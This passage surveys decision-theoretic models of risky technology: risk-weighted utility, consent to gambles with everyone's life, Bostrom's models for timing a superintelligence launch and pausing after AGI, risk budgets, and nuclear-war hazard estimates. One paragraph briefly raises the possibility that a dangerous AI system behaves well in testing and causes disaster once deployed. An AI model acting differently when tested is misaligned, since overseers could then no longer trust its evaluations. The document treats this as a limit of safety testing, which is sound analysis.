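The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility describes this attitude mathematically. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome and moves up through the better ones, adding each improvement multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If R(p) equals p, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-avoidant person might use R(p) = p^1.5. For Sheila's gamble, the worst outcome is 0, and the improvement of 100 has a probability of 0.5.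 Since 0.5^1.5 is about 0.35, the gamble is worth about 35 birds to her, and she should take the certain 49.

The same weighting lowers the break-even probability of extinction for a technology. If extinction counts as zero and R(p) = p^k, that probability becomes 1 − (W0/W1)^(1/k). With k = 1.5, it drops from 50% to 37% for a technology that doubles welfare, from 7.1% to 4.8% for Jones's infinite consumption with γ = 2, and from 97% to 91% in Bostrom's go/no-go model.

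### Why a risk-avoidant person might favour extinction

Extinction is the worst outcome in each of those gambles. Pettigrew considers what follows if another outcome would be worse. He addresses longtermists, who hold that the most urgent priority is to secure a long and good future for humanity. They usually want to prevent extinction, but survival could also lead to a billion years of misery, for instance if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else.

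Pettigrew assigns values and probabilities to four possible futures, measuring value in years of extraordinarily happy life. The last two columns show how much each future contributes to the total, first under expected utility and then with k = 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Contribution, expected utility | Contribution, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | +100 trillion | +0.32 trillion |
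| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | +0.1 trillion | +0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

Under expected utility, the happy future contributes a hundred times as much as the miserable one takes away. Risk weighting cuts that contribution by a factor of about 300, because the happy future is both the best outcome and very unlikely, so the total becomes negative. On these numbers, a moderately risk-avoidant donor should prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity over one that tries to prevent extinction.

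Pettigrew found that this ranking held for the different probabilities of extinction he tried. It is less secure if the happy future is worth more than he assumed, perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give. With k = 1.5, the ranking reverses if the happy future is worth more than about 2.5 times what he assumed, but with k = 1.6 it holds even at eight times.

The probability of the miserable future is at least as important. If it were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, that future would contribute only −0.15 trillion, and preventing extinction would again be the better choice. It is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish those two probabilities. The calculation is therefore a poor guide to action, but it shows that risk avoidance is not always a reason to protect humanity's survival. Risk avoidance counts against whichever option makes the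 worst future more likely. A risk-avoidant person could consider a technology that might create a permanent tyranny worse than one that might kill everyone.

Pettigrew then extends the argument to donors who are not risk avoidant themselves. He describes a climber who leads a roped group of eight and must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section, without time to consult the others. If she falls, everyone falls. The eight agree about the odds and about how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would want to go on and three would want to turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who exposes others to harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

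Buchak's own principle is stricter. She says that unless we know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they had the most risk-avoidant reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strong, since some reasonable people would reject nuclear power and it can still be permissible for a government to build the plants. But he expects most future people to be fairly cautious, as most people are now, so even his weaker version might favour extinction. He does not say we should act on this. Many readers will conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's assumptions, and Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude.

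### Choosing for people who may never exist

Mogensen argues that respect for other people's attitudes to risk cannot support Pettigrew's conclusion. He asks us to choose for two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who both use the risk function R(p) = p². We can give them 5 units of welfare each, or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Each would value the toss at 0.5² × 11 = 2.75, so both would prefer the 5.

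Pettigrew's method adds up everyone's welfare before it applies the risk weighting. The total is certain to be 11 with the toss and 10 without it, so the method favours the toss, even though Afryea and Beom-seok both oppose it. Pettigrew discusses a similar case and replies that any plausible theory would choose an option guaranteed to produce more total welfare. Mogensen accepts that a utilitarian should toss the coin, but objects that nobody can justify the toss as a way of respecting their attitudes to risk.

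Respecting people's attitudes to risk would mean working out what the gamble is worth to each person before adding up the results. A utilitarian can't do that, because it sometimes means choosing an option that is certain to be worse overall. Pettigrew aims his argument at people who want to maximise total welfare, so they have no obvious reason to adopt the cautious attitude his conclusion requires.

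A further difficulty is that decisions about extinction determine who will exist. To work out what a gamble is worth to Afryea, we need to know her welfare in every possible outcome, but Mogensen thinks she has no level of welfare in an outcome where she is never born. Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid this problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future.

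We could also work out each person's prospects assuming their population exists, and then apply the risk weighting across the possible populations. Mogensen shows that this gives absurd results. In his example, adding one person with a life worth living to one of three equally likely outcomes lowers the value of the gamble from 6.67 to 4.55. The added person makes two outcomes contain the same population, so the method merges them and applies the risk weighting twice.

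Mogensen knows of no rule that both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary. We therefore can't settle whether to develop a hazardous technology by presuming caution on behalf of future people. The case of living people is different because we can ask them about their attitudes to risk.

### Consent to a gamble with everyone's life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says that asking the people at risk is a moral requirement. He had already argued in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, that a gamble with everyone's life needs informed consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban on superintelligence, which he considers somewhat excessive, but he thinks it is reasonable to require consent from at least a solid majority of the world's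 population.

Häggström criticises Bostrom's 2026 paper for not mentioning consent, an omission that he says suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". The criticism is especially strong because Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, and a surgeon who correctly believes that an operation would extend a patient's life still needs the patient's permission. Even if a threshold of 97% correctly marks when the gamble would be good for people, we would still need to determine who may take it on their behalf.

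Häggström also doubts that the gamble would be good for people alive today by their own standards. Bostrom measures well-being by the length and quality of life, but many people also care about what happens after they die. Bostrom suggests that concern for others roughly cancels out, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would hurry for theirs. Häggström points out that this ignores any concern for later generations. He expects that most people would find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but a vote would test it.

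Consent from a majority would leave several problems unsolved. The minority who refused would face the same danger, and future people could not vote. The consent would also have to be informed, which is difficult when experts disagree widely about the size of the risk.

Bostrom has replied to critics that he treats the person-affecting view as one component of a more plausible mixed view, and does not endorse it all things considered. He thinks it useful to work out what each component implies before combining them. He adds that his earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. He also states in the paper that he is not recommending any particular policy.

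In the paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. Häggström calls the passage where he does this a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown the conclusions as merely what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing which perspective to publish first, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom's defence is reasonable as an account of philosophical method, and the danger of misuse does not make his calculations wrong. But a reader who wants to know whether to launch also needs the other components, and the calculation with 10^18 years of life shows how much even a small weight on future people can change the answer.

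### The people who lose most by waiting

Bostrom's strongest reply to calls for delay is that waiting also endangers people, some more than others. Suppose one person can expect to live another five years and another can expect 60, and each faces a constant hazard rate for individual death. A five-year delay gives the first person a 63% chance of dying before the launch and the second an 8% chance.

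They should also accept different risks. If a successful launch added 20 years to each life, the break-even probability would be 80% for the person with five years left and 25% for the person with 60. People whose lives are going badly should also accept more risk, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that old, ill, poor or unhappy people should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

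Many moral views give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that these views favour launching earlier than a simple sum of welfare would. Average remaining life expectancy is lower in poor countries than in rich ones, even though their populations are younger, so their youth does not give them more time to wait.

Someone could object that an 80-year-old has already had a full life, so the young, who have not, deserve priority. On that view, the best launch date would be considerably later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which a successful AI might remove. He also cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most.

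The argument that appeals to the interests of the worse off works only if the benefits reach them. An AI that could cure ageing would do little for a poor patient who could not afford the treatment, and Bostrom's paper leaves out most questions about who would receive the gains. Even if everyone benefited, consent would still be needed. Old, ill and poor people have a strong claim to be heard before anyone imposes a delay on them, and an equally strong claim to be asked for consent before anyone launches a technology that could kill them.

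## When waiting is worth its cost

The break-even probabilities so far compare launching a technology with never launching it. Society can often launch later instead, once researchers understand the technology better or have made it safer. Launching now may therefore be better than never launching but worse than launching in ten years.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out the basic argument in 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area now or preserve it for the time being. People who preserve it can still build if they later learn that development would be more valuable, but people who build can't get the wilderness back if they learn that it was worth more. Claude Henry made the same point independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. A planner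 who looks only at average future values, and ignores the better information to come, will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

Option value is the value of being able to act on information that arrives later. Suppose that a technology would bring benefits worth 10 million lives in each of the next two decades. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden flaw, in which case it brings no benefit and costs 100 million lives, and nobody can undo the launch. In millions of lives, the expected gain from launching now is

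0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

This is better than never launching. But suppose a decade of research would reveal for certain whether the flaw exists. Society could wait, launch the technology only if it is sound, and get one decade of benefits, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 10 = 9 million lives. Waiting gives up expected benefits worth 9 million lives but avoids an expected loss of 10 million.

All of the value of waiting comes from the research. Without it, a launch in the second decade would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and society would do better to give up the technology. If the research finds an existing flaw with probability d, waiting is worth 9 − 10 × (1 − d), which beats an immediate launch only when d is above 90%.

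Irreversibility matters just as much. If people could withdraw a flawed technology after losing 10 million lives instead of 100 million, launching now would be worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 million lives, and using the technology would reveal the flaw.

Option value does not always favour caution, because delay can also have irreversible effects. Someone who dies during an extra decade of research will never benefit from a later launch.

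### A rule for the launch date

In practice, safety may improve gradually instead of all at once. Let p be the chance that a launch causes catastrophe, and suppose that safety research makes p fall at a rate r a year. Let h be the background hazard, the yearly chance of dying or being destroyed by something else before the launch. The chance of surviving t years of waiting and then launching successfully is

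e^(−ht) × (1 − p).

Waiting a little longer has a cost and a benefit. The cost, per year, is h × (1 − p), the chance of losing a future that a launch would have secured. The benefit is r × p, the amount by which the launch risk falls. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, so the best moment to launch comes when

p = h/(h + r).

If p is already below this level, the best time is now.

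This simplified rule does not discount the future, and it treats life before the launch as worth nothing compared with life afterwards. It also assumes that a successful launch ends the background danger and that h and r never change.

Suppose the launch risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. If h is the hazard rate for individual death, about 1 in 40 a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20%, which takes about 9 years. If h is the hazard rate for existential catastrophe, say 1 in 1,000 a year, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 39 years.

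| | Launch now | Launch after 9 years | Launch after 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that an average living person reaches a successful launch | 50% | 64% | 37% |
| Chance that humanity reaches one | 50% | 79% | 95% |

For the average person alive today, waiting 39 years is worse than launching immediately at a 50% risk. For humanity, launching after 9 years instead of 39 lowers the chance of survival by 16 percentage points. Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree by 30 years about the launch date, because their moral views lead them to use different hazards for h. Someone who holds the person-affecting view uses the hazard of individual death, while someone who holds the impersonal view uses the hazard of existential catastrophe.

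Many people would want something in between. A commenter on the online version of Bostrom's paper supposed that people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice delays the launch from about 8 months from now to 11 years from now. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch drops from about 19% to 6%. In this case, acting on even a limited concern for later generations makes the launch much safer.

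### Binder's model

Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom calls "minimalist", uses the existential version of the rule. It compares the existential risk that builds up while humanity waits with the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. The launch is worth some risk because a working superintelligence could protect humanity from other threats, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Binder's example uses the same figures as the existential case above and gives the same launch risk of about 1%.

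In Binder's model, if the background hazard never falls towards zero, it is better to launch eventually, however dangerous the technology is. A constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain, and even a 1% chance of lasting safety is better than that. But this conclusion depends on ignoring the value of life before the launch. Bostrom's model includes those years. In it, if the risk of launching stayed at 99%, people would live an average of 14 more years with a launch and 40 without one, so they should never launch. Humanity might also lower the background hazard in other ways, such as reducing the danger of nuclear war, which would give it more time to wait.

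Binder's model also suggests that safety research can backfire when a selfish actor controls the launch. Under the timing rule, a government that sees a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a war should accept a launch risk of about 9%, although humanity should accept only 1%. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%, the government will launch when it would otherwise have waited.

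### How discounting and caution change the date

Bostrom's basic timing model has the same structure as Binder's, but uses the hazard of individual death. Bostrom finds that it is best to launch when the launch risk has fallen to (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r), where m0 is the yearly hazard before the launch and m1 is the yearly hazard after a successful one. Since m1 is tiny, this is almost the same as the simple rule. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

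He then discounts future years by 3% a year, makes life after the launch twice as good as life before it, and finally includes the reluctance to gamble with years of life, again set at 0.26. The table shows the best delay after each step.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Starting risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Starting risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
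| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also, life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, reluctance to gamble | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

*Delays from Bostrom's timing models.*

Discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. As in the go/no-go model, it lowers the risk worth taking for a longer life, which favours waiting. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting also makes people impatient for it to begin. When the difference in quality is large enough, this impatience outweighs the lower tolerance for risk, and the best date is earlier.

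A better future can justify only so much haste. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best under Bostrom's formula only if the risk were below (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r), where ρ is the discount rate. With 3% discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the limit is 34%. Above it, waiting improves people's chance of reaching that future.

The optimal delay is longest when safety progress is neither very slow nor very fast. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal delay in the basic model is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify waiting, while very fast progress removes most of it after a short wait.

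Bostrom concludes that even with the refinements, the best delays are usually modest. This is fair for the middle column of the table, where every delay is about 7 to 11 years, but much less convincing for slow progress, where the best delay jumps from zero to 29 years and back to zero. A modest delay also leaves a great deal of danger. With all three refinements and a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, people would launch with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

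### A pause once the system exists

The calculations so far assume that a launch is possible today and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's multiphase model drops both assumptions. Before anyone has built AGI, safety researchers have to work with theories and weaker systems. Once AGI exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and perhaps use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at this point, followed by slower gains as researchers run out of easy problems.

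One of his eight scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, looks like this.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI exists | 5 years | 10% | 30% |
| First work on the real system | 3.6 months | 70% | 21% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 15% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% | 9% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling |

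The best policy here is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI becomes available and then launch, once the risk has fallen to about 15%. The best pause would be only 3.6 months if the starting risk were 20%, and 4.5 years if it were 95%.

The simple timing rule shows why the pause ends where it does. With the hazard of individual death, the best risk at which to launch is 8% while the risk is falling by 25% a year, but 19% once the fall slows to 10% a year. If the risk is 15%, waiting is therefore worthwhile during the fast stage but not once that stage ends. The change comes from the slower reduction in risk, not from any sudden improvement in the system's safety.

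Many of the best pauses in Bostrom's scenarios last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because he assumes that safety progress slows down at those points. Nobody has measured how long the rapid progress would last, so these lengths come from his assumptions about safety research. The qualitative advice is more robust. If researchers learn fastest from the finished system, a month of pause is more useful after they have it than before.

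Bostrom also considers what happens if society can bring AGI forward. He advises developing it quickly and then pausing before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the same scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best policy is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, four years earlier than if AGI arrived on its default date.

The advice to hurry depends on whether the hazard of waiting is individual mortality or existential risk. In the scenario, the faster route has a launch risk of about 10%, compared with 8% on the slower one. The average person has a 10% chance of dying during four years of waiting, so for that person the extra launch risk is worth taking. But an existential hazard of 0.1% a year adds only 0.4 percentage points over four years, so humanity should take the slower route. The best length of pause changes even more. With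 a starting risk of 50%, it rises from 1.3 years under individual mortality to almost four decades under the existential hazard, if we ignore discounting and the value of life before the launch.

Even on the person-affecting view, medical progress from sources other than AGI would lengthen the best pause. In one scenario, where the system already exists and has a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch, it would rise to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in mortality around the arrival of AGI would more likely be an increase, because new weapons can spread faster than new medicines can pass clinical trials. Higher mortality would shorten the best pause.

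### Letting test results set the date

Decision-makers who fix the length of a pause in advance cannot adjust it to what they learn during the pause. In Bostrom's last model, decision-makers do not know the risk when AGI becomes available, and they consider 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk on the same schedule as before. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails equals its current risk.

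A simpler case shows how tests help. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a risk of 5% or 80%, so the average risk is 42.5%. It passes a test 95% of the time if its risk is 5%, and 20% of the time if its risk is 80%. One pass lowers the average risk to 18%, and one failure raises it to 76%. A decision-maker might reasonably launch soon after several passes and keep working after several failures, although nobody could have chosen the right date in advance. Waiting has option value here too, because the decision can still change.

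| Scenario | Average wait, no tests | Average wait, with tests | Average launch risk, no tests | Average launch risk, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI in 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| AGI available now | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% |

*Two of Bostrom's scenarios. Waits start when AGI becomes available.*

Tests do not always make the launch safer. If AGI is available now, good results allow many launches to happen sooner, which slightly raises the average risk. Bostrom still counts this as an improvement because people get the benefits earlier. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk would use the same tests to demand more safety rather than to launch earlier.

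In the scenario with AGI in 5 years, the average pause is under 5 months if the true starting risk is 1% and 5.6 years if it is 99%. The overall gain is small, at most 3.6% of expected utility in any of the eight scenarios, partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent and fairly crude tests. These tests can distinguish a terrible system from a reasonable one, but hardly a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They are also useless if the people in charge have already decided to launch.

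### Adopting a technology gradually

Bostrom treats the launch as a single event. Many technologies instead spread from one industry to another, and society can speed up or slow down their adoption as it learns. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how fast to adopt such technologies in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may be open to disastrous misuse. If a disaster occurs, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot go back to the old one, so part of the damage is irreversible. As time passes without a disaster, society becomes more confident that the technology is safe.

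They find that adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating. Suppose that using the technology for a year is worth 10 units in each of two sectors and carries a 2% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause a loss of 100 units in a sector that can switch back and 800 in one that cannot. The expected losses are 2 and 16, so only the first sector should adopt. If use without a disaster later lowers the chance to 1%, the expected loss in the second sector falls to 8, and it should adopt too.

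Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth can be a reason for slower adoption when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. If a sector cannot switch away from a dangerous technology, the damage increases as the technology becomes more powerful, and that future damage can grow faster than the benefit of adopting it today. Firms will adopt too quickly if they do not bear all of the damage. A single rule or tax for every sector helps but generally isn't enough, because the harm and the ability to switch back differ between sectors.

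This is a better guide to recoverable harms than to extinction. Keeping AI out of hospitals or power grids limits the damage a failure can do there, but would not help if a system used only in software companies could kill everyone. People can learn from small accidents in one sector before extending the technology to another, but they cannot learn from an existential catastrophe, and a long period without one may be weak evidence that none is coming.

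### Time, tests and control

The timing models assume that risk falls by a fraction r each year, but time alone does not make a technology safer. If researchers lose their funding or their access to the most advanced systems during a delay, r could fall close to zero, and the delay would then do only harm. Making research more effective is better than giving it more time. In the example with a 50% starting risk and the hazard of individual death, doubling r from 10% to 20% lets people launch after 7.5 years instead of 9, at a risk of 11% instead of 20%. The average person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 64% to 74%.

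A constant rate of progress also implies that lowering the risk from 2% to 1% takes no longer than lowering it from 50% to 25%. The case for the 39-year wait relies on this, since 30 of those years go into reducing the risk from 20% to 1%. If researchers could never get the risk below 5%, they would come close to that level after several decades, and waiting much longer would add little safety. Humanity would then have to decide whether to launch at all by comparing a 5% launch risk with the background hazard of living without the technology.

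Tests can also mislead. Bostrom's model assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail the test, but such a system might behave well during testing and cause a disaster once people rely on it. If the system with an 80% risk in the earlier example passed as often as the safer one, the average risk after a pass would still be 42.5%, but decision-makers who believed that the test worked would think the risk had fallen to 18%.

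The last assumption in the models is that somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom writes that "Nobody has full control over AGI timelines" and warns that a badly designed pause could leave the world in more danger than no pause. A developer with rivals also faces the hazard that someone more reckless will launch first. Suppose the developer puts this chance at 20% a year and is sure that the rival's launch would be catastrophic. Adding individual mortality of 2.5% gives an h of 22.5%, and with r at 10%, the risk at which it is best to launch rises from 20% to 69%. A developer whose launch risk is 50% should then launch immediately, and a rival who reasons the same way should try to launch even sooner.

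Even a single authority in full control might keep postponing the date until it is too late. Bostrom notes that people often put off an unpleasant step when the moment arrives, as swimmers do at the edge of cold water. The officials in charge might also always be people who are neither very old nor very ill, and so can wait. By the time they are old, younger officials with their own reasons for delay may have replaced them.

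## Failure rates and the survival of civilisation over time

The calculations so far consider one technology at a time, but civilisation will face many hazardous technologies and has to survive all of them. If twenty technologies each carry an independent, one-off 1% risk of existential catastrophe, the chance of surviving all twenty is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

A society that maximises expected value could accept a far more dangerous series of technologies. Suppose each one carries a 5% risk of destroying civilisation and raises welfare just enough to offset that risk. The chance of surviving all twenty is only 36%, but the survivors would be 2.8 times as well off, so the whole series also breaks even in expected value. A reliability engineer would still object, because civilisation must not fail even once and this series has a 64% chance of destroying it.

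On the reliability view, the quantity to manage is the total hazard over time, not the merit of each gamble. Write λ for the yearly hazard rate for existential catastrophe from all causes together. If λ stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−λt).

If the hazard changes from year to year, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces λt. A hazard of 1% a year adds up to 1 over a century, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe. To have a 99% chance of surviving the century, a society needs to keep the total to about 0.01, or an average of 1 in 10,000 a year.

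### Dividing up a risk budget

That limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a risk budget shared by all sources of danger. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes pose an existential hazard of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, about 1% of the budget. If twenty dangerous technologies shared the rest equally, each could carry a hazard of about 1 in 200,000 a year. A single launch with a one-off risk of 1% would use up a century's budget.

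The number of people who control a technology matters as much as the technology itself. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2018) supposes that E people could each end civilisation, each with a yearly chance P of doing so. The hazard is then about E × P, and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years.

To estimate E for a future genetic technique, Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If each had a 1 in 100 million chance a year of ending civilisation, the hazard would be 0.18% a year and the median survival time about 390 years. Staying within the budget would require each scientist's annual chance to be below 1 in 1.8 billion. Sotos assumes that no defence stops an attack once someone starts it, so good defences would greatly improve the outlook.

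### Nines of reliability

Engineers often express reliability as a number of nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, apply this measure to existential risk. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p).

Any figure for the chance of survival also needs a time period. A 99% chance of surviving each year is two nines, but it gives only a 37% chance of surviving a century, or 0.2 nines. A civilisation needs four nines a year, a 99.99% chance of surviving each year, to have two nines over a century.

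For most systems, engineers can stop reducing the risk once it is acceptable. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risk has no such point, because one failure is permanent. If the hazard is constant, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9% a year, divides the hazard by ten and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average. Cutting the hazard from 1% a year to 0.1% adds 900 years to the average survival time, and the next nine adds 9,000.

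This argument depends on counting distant years as fully as near ones. On the person-affecting view, extra nines soon stop mattering, because people die of other causes. Someone who would otherwise expect to live another 40 years can expect about 29 if the existential hazard is 1% a year, 38 if it is 0.1%, and just under 40 if it is 0.01%. The first extra nine adds about ten years, and the second adds less than a year and a half.

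### How fast the hazard has to fall

A constant hazard λ, however small, eventually destroys a civilisation, because the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt), which approaches zero as t grows. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) finds that a positive chance of lasting for ever requires the yearly hazard to keep falling, fast enough that its sum over all years is finite.

If the hazard falls by a constant percentage each year, its total over all future years is roughly the starting hazard divided by that percentage. A hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 3% a year adds up to a third, so the chance of surviving forever is e^(−1/3), or about 72%.

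| Hazard, starting at 1% a year | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% a year | 53% | 37% | 37% |
| Falls by 3% a year | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| Halves after 100 years, falls to a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on | 50% | 9% | 0% |

In the last row, the hazard gets as close to zero as one likes, but so slowly that the total still grows without limit.

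"For ever" here means that people never destroy their own civilisation. It leaves out natural disasters, because one would eventually end civilisation anyway. Nobody can guarantee that a hazard will keep falling for ever. If the hazard in the third row stopped falling once it reached 0.01% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about 27%.

### Nuclear deterrence as a system that can fail

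Martin Hellman, a professor emeritus of electrical engineering at Stanford, treats nuclear deterrence as a system with a failure rate. Nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other, so he can't count past failures. Instead he looks at how often events have gone part of the way towards such a war.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman illustrates the method with Concorde, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire, and the plane crashed. The whole sequence had never happened before, but its first steps had. Concorde's tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. Hellman thinks a risk analysis might well have led to the fleet being grounded before the crash.

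He published his first analysis of deterrence in 2008 and explains it in lecture notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). To keep the task manageable, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba.

| Step | Chance | Yearly rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a Cuban crisis | 3 times in 50 years | 6% |
| It leads to a major crisis | 1 in 3 | 2% |
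| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% to 50% | 0.2% to 1% |
| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% to 50% | 0.02% to 0.5% |

The first two rows come from history, and the last two are judgements. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman gave Bundy's figure little weight because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes. The captain of one submarine reportedly ordered his crew to arm a torpedo before another officer persuaded him to back down.

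Hellman now prefers a simpler estimate with fewer inputs that could be wrong. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) argues that a rate of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because the chance of surviving the previous 60 years would have been less than 1 in 500. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it would mean that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. At the rate of one major crisis in 66 years, that period would contain about fifteen crises like the one in 1962. This leaves 1% a year as the nearest power of ten, with a range from about 0.3% to 3%. A child born today who would otherwise live 85 years would then have a 25% to 92% chance of living to see a nuclear war.

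The upper limit is well supported, but the lower one is much less secure. The chance of sixty years without nuclear war would be 55% at a rate of 1% a year and 94% at 0.1%, so the record barely distinguishes between the two rates. With one major crisis in 66 years, Bundy's odds would imply a rate of 0.015% a year, and Kennedy's a rate of 0.5% to 0.8%. For major crises alone to produce a rate of 1% a year, each would need a two-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. Hellman's central figure therefore requires either very dangerous crises or a large contribution from smaller ones.

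He also assumes a constant rate, although he thinks a single month in 1962 probably contained more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Survival depends on the total hazard and not on when it occurs, so a constant rate still gives the right total if it is the right average. It would be misleading if leaders were becoming steadily more careful or more reckless.

Other objections concern the method. Hellman acknowledges that a cooling pump in a nuclear power station usually either works or does not, whereas crises vary by degree and depend on human decisions. Scouras, in *Reflections*, concludes that probabilistic risk assessment, historical case studies, expert judgement and the theory of complex systems are each insufficient alone, and that analysts have to combine them.

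Reducing one part of the risk can raise another. Deterrence may work partly because leaders fear that any use of nuclear weapons could escalate without limit. Smaller arsenals would make the worst war less destructive, but *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* raises the possibility that they would make war more likely.

Hellman's figures are for nuclear war, not existential catastrophe. If 1 in 10 such wars were existential catastrophes, a 1% yearly rate of war would mean a yearly existential hazard of 1 in 1,000, ten times the total budget of 1 in 10,000. Disarmament that halved the share of wars that were existential catastrophes would reduce this hazard only if it less than doubled the rate of war.

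### What one safer century is worth

In his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that safety work is most valuable when the hazard is high. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), he is responding to estimates such as a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century.

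In his simplest model, every century is worth v and carries the same risk r of extinction. If people survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Safety work that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by f × r. Its value is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

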